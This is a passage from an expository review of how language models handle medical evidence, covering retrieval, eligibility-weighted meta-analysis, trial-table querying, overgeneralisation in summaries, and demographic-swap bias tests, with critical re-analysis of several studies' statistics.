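In practice, the model reads what a search engine retrieves. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested how much this matters, using 1,752 health claims from five collections. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. They report macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

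| Input | Language models | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Claim and PubMed search results | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Claim and the collection's own evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The classifiers are small programs trained to choose a verdict without writing any text. Search results made them much worse. For three of them, Deka and Singh report that search results turned right verdicts into wrong ones at a rate of about 28%, and wrong verdicts into right ones at a rate of 14% to 16%.

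On average, the search results barely helped the language models, but they did not hurt them either. When the models also had to write out the evidence for their verdict, the best score was 0.431 with a search and 0.450 without. Giving the models the right evidence nearly doubled the score in the table, although some of that evidence was a fact-checker's analysis that would have made the verdict fairly obvious.

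The effect of search varied widely between collections, which the averages don't show. Search results raised the language models' score from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA. Its questions come from research abstracts, and the search found the original abstract for 90% of them. On PUBHEALTH, which covers health news and rumours, search results lowered the score from 0.257 to 0.224. PubMed nearly always has something on the same topic as these claims, but often has nothing that settles them.

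Deka and Singh therefore recommend searching only when it is likely to help. In a simulation, using search results only for collections where they had helped raised the language models' score to 0.381. That is still far below 0.648, and the collections were chosen using the same test data.

They did not test claims about particular groups of patients, where the same problem seems likely. A search about statins for the 84-year-old with kidney disease would find many good trials in younger, healthier people, and a model could easily cite those.

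### Weighting trials by whom they enrolled

One response is to have software compare the patients in each trial with the patients of interest. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes EligMeta, a system that does this in a meta-analysis. The user names a target trial whose patients resemble the group in question. A language model reads the entry criteria of all the trials and writes penalty rules for important differences, each with a severity between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then applies the rules and does the arithmetic.

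A trial's total penalty, p, is the sum of the penalties that apply to it. With P as the largest total among the trials, the software converts each penalty to a match score f, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst one:

f = (e^(−γp) − e^(−γP)) / (1 − e^(−γP))

The setting γ controls how fast the score falls. A second setting, B, makes sure that no trial drops out altogether:

S = B + (100 − B) × f

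Each trial's weight is its S divided by the total of all the S values. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on vomiting caused by olaparib, a cancer drug, in four trials. The target is the trial by Golan and colleagues, the only one in pancreatic cancer. With their stated settings, γ = 0.5 and B = 20, the formulas give:

| Trial | Cancer | Risk ratio for vomiting | Penalty | S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
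| Golan | Pancreatic | 1.32 | 0 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Ledermann | Ovarian | 2.25 | 1.8 | 37 | 0.21 |
| Moore | Ovarian | 2.74 | 2.8 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Pujade-Lauraine | Ovarian | 1.95 | 2.8 | 20 | 0.11 |

These weights multiply the usual ones, which depend on each trial's size and number of events. Zhao and colleagues report slightly different weights (0.52, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13), which match a B of 25. With their weights, the Golan trial's share of the result rises from 14% to 35%, and the pooled risk ratio falls from 2.18 to 1.97.

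The method states its assumptions, so readers can check them, and in this example they would find a mistake. The heaviest penalty, 0.9, is for trials that required several earlier rounds of platinum chemotherapy. Ledermann's trial required at least two, while Moore's enrolled newly diagnosed patients after their first, so only Ledermann's should receive this penalty. But the five penalties can add up to Moore's total of 2.8 only if the 0.9 is included, and to Ledermann's 1.8 only if it is left out. The two totals may have been swapped. Swapping them back gives a pooled risk ratio of about 2.03.

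The confidence interval is also wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that reweighting narrowed it from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20, but they used a shortened version of a formula meant for odds ratios. The standard formula for risk ratios gives roughly 1.5 to 2.6, so the reweighted estimate is less precise than the ordinary one. This is expected, because the new weights favour the smallest trial and the estimate therefore relies more on fewer patients.

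The effect may not differ between these patients at all. An interaction test comparing the Golan trial with the other three gives a p-value of about 0.15. Under the ICEMAN rules described earlier, chance would remain a likely explanation, and a reader should use the overall figure of 2.18 unless there is other strong evidence of a difference. EligMeta moves the estimate towards the target trial whether or not there is good reason to think the difference in patients matters.

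The formula can also exaggerate small mismatches, because the worst-matching trial always gets an S of B, however small its penalty. For example, if B is 20 and there are only two trials, one that matches perfectly and one with a penalty of 0.1, the second gets only a fifth of the first one's weight.

Nobody has yet shown that the reweighted estimates are more accurate. One could test this by leaving out a trial, predicting its result from the others with and without the eligibility weights, and repeating this over many meta-analyses. The olaparib example can't test this because the target trial is part of the pool. There may be no target trial for an 84-year-old with kidney disease, so someone would have to write the entry criteria for a hypothetical one.

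### Querying a table of trials

A missed trial can do more damage than a badly weighted one, because readers of the answer can't see that it is missing. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that aims to prevent this. It works on a table, already compiled by reviewers, of 159 records of trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug.

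Suppose a doctor asks which bladder cancer trials published in 2018 or later enrolled more than 500 patients. The language model and a set of fixed rules split the question into conditions and match each one to the spellings used in the table. The model then writes a database query that returns every matching record. If the question needs something the table doesn't record, such as which protein a drug targets, the query still selects the trials, and a short program or the model itself then works out the missing value for each one. The doctor can inspect the query, the list of trials and the rule for working out missing values.

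FD-SCoPE completed all 140 tasks modelled on doctors' questions, but seven simpler methods using the same language model each completed 127 to 137. On 1,500 harder questions, FD-SCoPE returned exactly the right table 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative.

FD-SCoPE's clearest advantage was in finding trials. On another 1,500 questions, which needed an unrecorded value, it found 99.3% of the relevant records, although about one in ten of the records it returned were irrelevant. When the language model read the whole table and picked the trials itself, it found 90.5%. This is good evidence for letting a database select the trials, at least when a table exists.

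Correcting the system's answers can also improve it. After Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave the system the right answers to 299 questions, its score for derived values on 1,201 others rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, the score fell from 100% to 6%, because the system applied a rule it had learned for a related class. The researchers conclude that an expert should approve each new rule.

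No clinician used the system in the study. The 140 tasks were generated from templates, and the corrections came from the answer key. All the results come from a single table about one type of drug.

FD-SCoPE does not weigh the evidence it finds, so a doctor or another program must still judge and combine the trials. It can select trials only by what the reviewers recorded. Their table covers cancer type, earlier treatment and whether a trial required a particular tumour marker. Roy Choudhury and colleagues do not describe fields for age limits or kidney function. If the table leaves them out, no query can find the trials that admitted an 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35.

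## Whether summaries keep the population that was studied

A model that has found the right trials and weighed them well can still mislead if its summary leaves out who took part. Dropping a few words is enough. The first sentence below describes the STAREE trial accurately, and the second is a plausible short version:

- In people aged 70 and over without moderate or severe kidney disease, atorvastatin reduced cardiovascular events by 30%.
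- Atorvastatin reduces cardiovascular events in older people.

The 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35 fits the second sentence but not the first. The second sentence also changes "reduced" to "reduces", which makes one trial's result read like a general fact. A doctor who sees only the short version cannot tell that the evidence is indirect for this patient.

### A test of whether models keep age

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, measured how well summaries keep information about age. Their dataset, DemogSummary, contains 44 systematic reviews covering about 1,200 studies. Fifteen of the reviews are about children, 14 about adults under 60 and 15 about people aged 60 and over. They gave a model the abstracts of the studies in a review and asked it to write an abstract for the whole review. They then compared the age terms in its summary, such as "older adults"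 or "aged 18–35", with those in the published review's abstract.

They score each summary on two quantities:

retention = reference age terms that appear in the summary / all reference age terms

hallucination penalty = age terms in the summary that match no reference term / all age terms in the summary

A term counts as matching if it is identical to a reference term or if software rates the two as similar enough in meaning. The Demographic Salience Score combines both quantities with a penalty for summaries that are too long. With the weights the researchers chose, it works out as:

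score = retention − hallucination penalty − length penalty

Negative scores count as zero. Suppose the published abstract has four age terms, and a summary of acceptable length includes two of them plus one that matches nothing. Retention is 2/4 and the hallucination penalty is 1/3, so the score is 2/4 − 1/3, or about 0.17.

The three models were GPT-4.1 Nano (a small OpenAI model), Qwen2.5-14B (an open Chinese model) and Longformer (an older model for long scientific documents). Each wrote one set of summaries from an ordinary prompt and another from a prompt that named the age group.

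| Reviews of | Model | Retention, ordinary prompt | Retention, age named | Hallucination penalty, ordinary prompt | Hallucination penalty, age named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | Qwen | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.06 |
| | Longformer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Qwen | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
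| | Longformer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Older adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| | Longformer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models kept the fewest age terms for adults, perhaps because writers treat adults as the default and often call them "patients". But most of the gap comes from Longformer, and GPT-4.1 Nano's scores for adults and children are too close to tell apart with about 15 reviews in each group.

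Naming the age group in the prompt did not reliably help. It lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adults from 0.81 to 0.62 but raised Qwen's from 0.78 to 0.93. Aghaebe and colleagues tested the differences between models but not those between prompts, so either change could be partly chance. They also noticed that this prompt produced more specific terms, such as "adult cardiac patients". If such a term did not match "adults" in the published abstract, the score would fall even though the summary was more informative.

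### Problems with the score

Two of Qwen's hallucination penalties, 1.14 and 2.06, are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion of the terms in a summary. This is probably because the code, as outlined in the paper's appendix, divides the number of unmatched terms by the number of reference terms, so a summary with twice as many unmatched terms as reference terms gets a penalty of 2. Under the formula printed in the paper, Qwen's 2.06 would be roughly 0.7, which is still by far the worst result for children.

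The word "hallucination" may also be too strong. The models read the abstracts of the studies, but the reference terms come from the review's abstract, so a term can be missing from the reference and still be true of one of the studies. One of the paper's examples of a hallucination is the word "prisoners" in a summary of research on helping young adults stop smoking. If one of the studies took place in a prison, the model was reporting it correctly. Retention has the opposite problem, because a reference term may not appear in any of the abstracts the models read. One term the models left out was a mean age of 73.66 years, which they could not have copied if the reviewers had calculated it themselves.

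The length penalty is unrelated to age but can determine the score. When the prompt named the age group, Qwen's summaries kept 98% of the terms for older adults and had a hallucination penalty of only 0.11, but they scored zero because they were too long. GPT-4.1 Nano also helped extract the age terms used for scoring, which may have favoured its own summaries.

The paper does not make clear which patients' summaries are most affected by hallucinated terms. In the abstract, Aghaebe and colleagues write that underrepresented populations are more prone to them, but in the introduction they say that summaries about adults have the most. The table supports neither statement fully. Averaged over the three models, the penalty with the ordinary prompt is about 0.34 for children, 0.35 for adults and 0.11 for older adults. When the prompt names the age group, children have the highest penalty and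 older adults still have the lowest.

The models are also small, and larger ones may do much better. But the task leaves out the hardest case. Every review in DemogSummary concerns a single age group, so nearly all the abstracts point to the same answer. In the invented trial described earlier, 1,000 of the 10,000 participants were over 75. A summary of a trial like that would have to keep the right age terms and also say that the trial included older people but too few to settle the question for them.

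### Conclusions that become broader

Age is only one of the details that a summary can lose. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), looked for broader wording of any kind. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles, and counted three kinds of broad conclusion:

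- a generic claim, which describes a whole category without a number or a word like "some" ("statins prevent heart attacks")
- a claim in the present tense about something a study found in the past
- a recommendation to act, where the original only described a result

Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 contained at least one such conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them far more often:

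| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are the percentages in the table minus the 20% for the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so the result doesn't mean that up to 73% of the summaries were wrong. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, nevertheless calls the broader claims "inaccurate conclusions". People also broaden findings when they write about science.

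The figures also don't show how often a model left out the patients. In one of the paper's examples, investigators had found that two specific doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar in young people better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 called the drug "effective and safe" for young people with type 2 diabetes, dropping the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks but keeping the age group. The paper also prints nine randomly selected examples, seven of them about health. Judging by the quoted text, only one of those seven summaries clearly loses part of the description of the patients. The original compared two drugs for preventing blood clots after hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, and the summary omits the osteoarthritis. Seven examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that models drop the patient group much less often than they broaden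 a claim in some other way.

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may backfire, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does. Another possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries. A summary was counted as broad if it contained a single broad claim, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

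Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened the conclusions of 22 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about four times in 100,000. The difference is not significant in the paper's regression (p = 0.064), probably because the regression also has to separate each model's effect from those of the prompt and the temperature setting.

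Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, by having the models summarise 100 medical articles that the experts had already summarised. The odds ratio for drawing a broad conclusion was 4.85, which Peters and Chin-Yee describe as the models being nearly five times as likely to do so. An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, however. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, the same odds ratio would put the models at 76%, slightly less than twice as many. The gap is still large, but the comparison left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and press officers might have done worse.

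### Is a broader summary a worse one?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee mostly measured departures from the wording of abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion section, where they explain what their results might mean for people outside the study. Readers may want a summary to do some of that too. On this view, many of the supposed errors are ordinary scientific inferences.

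This is a fair criticism of the headline numbers. A treatment's relative effect is often similar in people of different ages (see the earlier section on subgroups), so a general claim based on a trial in one age group may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that science needs to generalise and that simple wording makes research easier to understand.

Investigators may have kept a claim narrow because they lacked evidence for a broader one. A doctor who relies on the broader version might give a treatment to someone for whom it is unsafe. For example, "tranexamic acid reduces deaths from bleeding after an injury" is a good short summary of the CRASH-2 trial for most purposes, but it omits that patients treated after three hours were more likely to die of bleeding than those given a placebo. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether it left out a detail like this or a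 harmless one, such as the name of the hospital.

Readers also differ in how widely they think a broad claim applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people short research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants rated how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. For generic claims, biomedical researchers' ratings were about half a point lower than laypeople's, while ChatGPT-5's were a quarter of a point higher and DeepSeek-V3.1's were half a point higher. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore have a narrower group in mind than a patient would assume.

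The researchers also asked how best to report a significant result of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred a version beginning "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, partly on the grounds that it was easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests", as the human participants did. But an earlier DeepSeek model had often broadened conclusions in its summaries, so the wording a model recommends may be a poor guide to how it writes.

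Careful wording need not make a summary less convincing. Participants found past-tense conclusions very slightly more credible than generic ones, although they trusted hedged versions a little less. Naming the patient group also adds only a few words, as in "Atorvastatin reduced events in people aged 70 and over." It therefore seems reasonable to be strict about keeping the patient group in a medical summary and less strict about other details, unless one of them changes who benefits.

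### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either 2025 experiment in full with 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same broadening, but he tested them only on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports a related medical test in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 200 registered trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. One person rated a sample of 51 on six aspects of faithfulness, each from 1 to 3, with 3 being best. The summaries scored lowest, averaging 1.55, on avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data. They did much better at avoiding selective reporting, averaging 2.71.

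None of the six ratings covers the patient group separately. The models would also have found the group hard to report, because they received seven fields from each trial's record, including its title, a brief summary and the results, but not the entry criteria. If a trial excluded people with kidney disease and none of those fields mentioned it, a model could not have reported the exclusion without breaking the instruction to use only the information supplied. Williams lists the selection of patients among the things doctors need from a summary, so a developer copying this design should add the entry criteria to the input.

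The best evidence on current models comes from outside medicine. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main claim in a report, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the claim. A separate model then rated the claim from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A rating of 3 or more meant the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed.

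About a quarter of the claims by GPT-5.6 Sol got such a rating, compared with around half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's, but Peters and Chin-Yee found the reverse, so advice to choose one company's models for this purpose may not last. The exact rates are uncertain, because a person who checked a sample of the claims rated 3 or more agreed with the rating for only 62% of them.

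The researchers repeatedly found a fault they call scope expansion, in which a report turns a result from one setting into a general rule. They do not say how common it was, but they cite earlier work by Tang and colleagues (2023) in which models summarising medical evidence left out details such as the subtype of a disease. This is the same fault, because it makes a result from one group of patients appear to apply more widely.

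Singha Roy and colleagues also tested two remedies on a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and on Claude Sonnet 5. One was to tell the model to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The other was to give it the full text of the documents its first report had cited.

| What the model had | Luna: claims rated 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
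| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped a little on its own, and together they more than halved the problem in both models. The accuracy prompt in 2025 failed, and these instructions may have worked better because they were more specific or because the models are newer.

The full documents probably matter because the systems seldom read them when working from web search. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and otherwise they relied on the extracts in the search results. These extracts can easily leave out details about who took part. The abstract of the STAREE protocol, for example, omits the kidney exclusion, so better instructions alone would not get it into a summary based on the abstract.

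## Experiments that change the patient's group

Researchers can test directly whether a patient's group affects a model's answers by giving the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's age, sex, pregnancy status or ethnicity. Whether the answer should change depends on the medical evidence, so a model can fail either by changing its answer without good reason or by not changing it when it should.

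Suppose a 32-year-old woman has high blood pressure, and her doctor asks a language model whether ramipril, a common treatment, would suit her. It often would, but in pregnancy ramipril can damage the fetus's kidneys, so the model should stop recommending it if a researcher adds that she is pregnant. Now suppose a man with a broken wrist needs pain relief, and the researcher changes his ethnicity from White to Black. The model should not switch to a weaker painkiller.

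A test that rewards only unchanged answers would catch the painkiller mistake but give full marks for recommending ramipril twice. If half the pairs in such a test were like the ramipril case, a model that ignored the patient entirely would score 100% despite getting half the pairs wrong.

Most tests of bias have this weakness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One of their two measures uses only the first half:

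difference awareness = questions where the model picks the right group / questions where the groups differ

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on this measure, and random guessing scores 33%. The other measure, contextual awareness, penalises a model for also treating groups differently where there is no difference. The questions are about law, religion and jobs, but the same two measures would work for medicine.

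Medicine also needs a way to mark cases that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the over-75s in the invented heart drug trial. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of prompts into three kinds: those whose answers should differ ("dependent"), those whose answers should match ("invariant"), and those whose answers may do either ("agnostic").

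### Is it the patient or the wording?

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) covers 9,346 emergency cases and separates the effect of a patient's sex from that of the name. For example, one version of a case changes a 59-year-old woman called Keisha into a man with the same name, and another keeps her female but renames her Aaliyah. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 edited hospital notes. About 25,000 of the edits change the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, and the rest change a vital sign such as blood pressure. The vital-sign edits are a useful comparison because a dangerous drop in blood pressure should affect the model's answer.

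Other researchers add a phrase instead of changing one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares each original case with versions that have one extra phrase, for example that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The altered cases differ from the original in length as well as content, so it would be safer to compare versions with different added phrases.

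Even a one-word edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the patient. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It changed its answer almost as often, in 14.1% of cases, when they paraphrased one sentence and left the patient's sex the same.

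The difference is about seven cases out of 919. By a rough calculation, sex could still account for changed answers in up to 4% of cases, but most of the 14.9% must come from the model's sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity is itself a problem, because a doctor who rephrases a question may get different advice.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which two Llama models had appeared to give different triage advice depending on the patient's sex and manner of writing. They compared the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for the smaller model when emotional language was added. None involved changing the patient's sex. But the experiment used only 100 cases and a strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

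Researchers who only count changed answers can also miss a consistent bias. In a test outside medicine, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's sex, in either direction, changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a man to a woman lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40% on average, and the opposite swap raised them. Changes due to wording go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so researchers should record the direction of each change as well as how many answers changed.

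### Diseases and groups in the training text

If models do treat groups differently, their training data may be the cause. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders, within a window of 50 to 250 tokens. White was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the diseases, and male was the most frequent gender for 59.

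They then asked what models had learned from this. For each disease, they measured how likely a model found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged the results over ten wordings and ranked the groups. They compared the rankings with the counts and, for the 15 diseases with suitable official data, with real US prevalence. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

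τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. For models trained only on The Pile, agreement with real prevalence was close to 0. Agreement with the counts was usually somewhat better, especially for gender, but still weak. No other model tested, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, scored above 0.35 against real prevalence, and the median was −0.05.

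Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in real-world medical knowledge, but their comparison can't show this for race. Their prevalence figures are rates within each group. Indigenous Americans often have the highest rate, but they are a small part of the population, so most patients with the same disease may still be White. A model that reflected this would correctly assign a higher probability to "patients are usually White", and would score badly. The raw counts have the same problem, and they also include phrases such as "white blood cells".

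This objection doesn't apply to sex, because there are about as many men as women. The models still did no better than chance at identifying which sex had the higher rate of a disease, although 15 diseases are too few for a precise estimate.

None of the alignment methods, which train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, brought Llama 2 closer to real prevalence, and neither did extra training on medical text. All the aligned versions moved towards women and away from Black patients when the sentences were in English. Training on example answers or on pairs of better and worse answers left the order of racial groups almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, changed the order more but made it no more accurate.

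These models are now old, but Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a newer example of alignment training increasing the differences between groups. They first fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it to score well with a reward model, a program that rates the quality of answers. Its answers improved, but the differences between paired answers grew, partly because the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described the person as White or male.

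In the researchers' best remedy, the reward model scores answers written for a woman and answers written for a man under the same prompt, with the man's answers reworded to refer to a woman. Training then reduces any gap between the average scores. With this remedy, the differences still grew, but more slowly. When the researchers applied it only to pairs labelled invariant, the model's answers stayed as good where the group did matter. The prompts were general requests, so the result may not carry over to medicine, but it suggests that developers can reduce unwanted differences without removing the wanted ones.

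### Patients that models invent

Researchers can also examine a model's assumptions by having it invent patients. This shows whom the model associates with a disease, though it isn't a swap because the case isn't held fixed. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini write 36,000 short case descriptions. They used ten prompts for each of 18 conditions, ran every prompt 100 times in each model and compared the invented patients with published US figures. The results for GPT-4 come from an earlier study by Zack and colleagues.

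| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions where at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions where the share of women was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The two newer models reason at length before they answer, but this did not make the patients they described more representative and may have made them less so. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" a group, but no figures.

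That phrase suggests the simple mistake of confusing a high rate of a disease in a group with a large share of the patients. If a group makes up 13% of the population and has twice everyone else's rate of a disease, it accounts for only 23% of the patients. A model that always invents a patient from that group overstates the group's share by 77 percentage points.

The task itself can also cause exaggeration. Each prompt ran separately, so the model couldn't balance the mix of patients across prompts. If 60% of people with a disease are men and the model always picks the likelier sex, all of its patients will be men. Docking and colleagues found that both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already in the majority. This exaggeration matters if a medical school uses a model to write practice cases, but it is weak evidence about what the model would advise for a real patient, which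 they did not test.

### Which of two children is at higher risk?

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to compare two healthy 10-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income. Each question said that all other conditions were equal and asked which child was more likely to become obese. A second version gave both children the same risk factor, such as four hours of screen time a day. The questions covered six topics, including diet, sleep and genetics. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

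The table shows in how many of the six topics a model chose the child named at the top when both children had the risk factor.

| Model | Black child over White | Hispanic child over White | Poorer child over richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
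| Grok-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen-3.5 Plus | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The correct answer depends on how one reads "all other conditions are equal". Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity than White children, so a model given no other information about the two children could reasonably pick the Black child. But researchers largely attribute the difference to food, income and neighbourhood. If those are equal too, ChatGPT's answer that the risks are the same is better. The best reply would explain this, but the scoring allowed only either child or "equal" as an answer.

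The models' inconsistency is easier to judge. Adding the same risk factor to both children seldom gives a reason to change which child is judged to be at higher risk, but it changed the models' verdict in 81 of 252 comparisons (32%). When the models compared city children with country children, the verdict changed 52% of the time. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, as in the paraphrasing experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that all seven models agreed on eight of the 36 comparisons, but their other results contradict this for at least three of the eight.

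The researchers also asked the models about a child without mentioning any group. No model brought up differences between groups in more than 22% of its answers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and GLM never mentioned them. A model's choice between two children may therefore be a poor guide to what it tells a parent who asks about one child.

### Word associations and decisions

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested whether hidden associations lead to unfair decisions. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, lists of words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" and had them assign each word to one of two groups, such as White and Black patients. There were 24 such pairings, covering race, income, religion and other traits. The score is:

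bias = share of positive words given to the favoured group + share of negative words given to the other group − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average was 0.38, with 0.61 for race and 0.56 for income and education. GPT-4o scored 0.997 for compliance in White and Black patients, close to the maximum for stereotyping.

In the decision task, a model wrote short profiles of two patients from different groups, then had to say which was more likely to be, for example, "adherent" and which "resistant". It followed the stereotype in 66.4% of valid answers, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a clear bias, but the model had to choose between the two patients, and judging who seems more adherent is not a treatment decision.

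In Jia and colleagues' results, models with stronger associations were less likely to make stereotyped choices, although the abstract says the opposite. The odds ratio is below 1 in all six categories. For race it is 0.166, which means that raising the bias score from 0 to 1 cuts the odds of a stereotyped choice by 83%. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers the model's safety training while subtler bias does not, but an error in coding the data could produce the same pattern. Either way, the word lists are a poor guide to decisions. The models had much stronger associations about income and education than about religion, but stereotyped decisions were far more common for religion.

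They also changed the demographic labels in hospital case reports, and reported a "bias rate" of 90% in GPT-4o's recommendations. This experiment is the closest to clinical use and is worth repeating with paraphrased reports for comparison.

### A rule that medicine withdrew

Sometimes the right answer to a swap changes over time. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. An equation from 2009 also used race:

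eGFR = estimate from creatinine, age and sex × 1.159 if the patient is Black

Two patients with the same blood test, age and sex could therefore fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If the equation gave a White patient an eGFR of 40, it gave a Black patient with the same results 46, and the limit for joining the STAREE trial was 45. The difference was more serious on the American waiting list for kidney transplants, where patients start to build up waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20. A White patient with an eGFR of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same results had an eGFR of 21 and did not.

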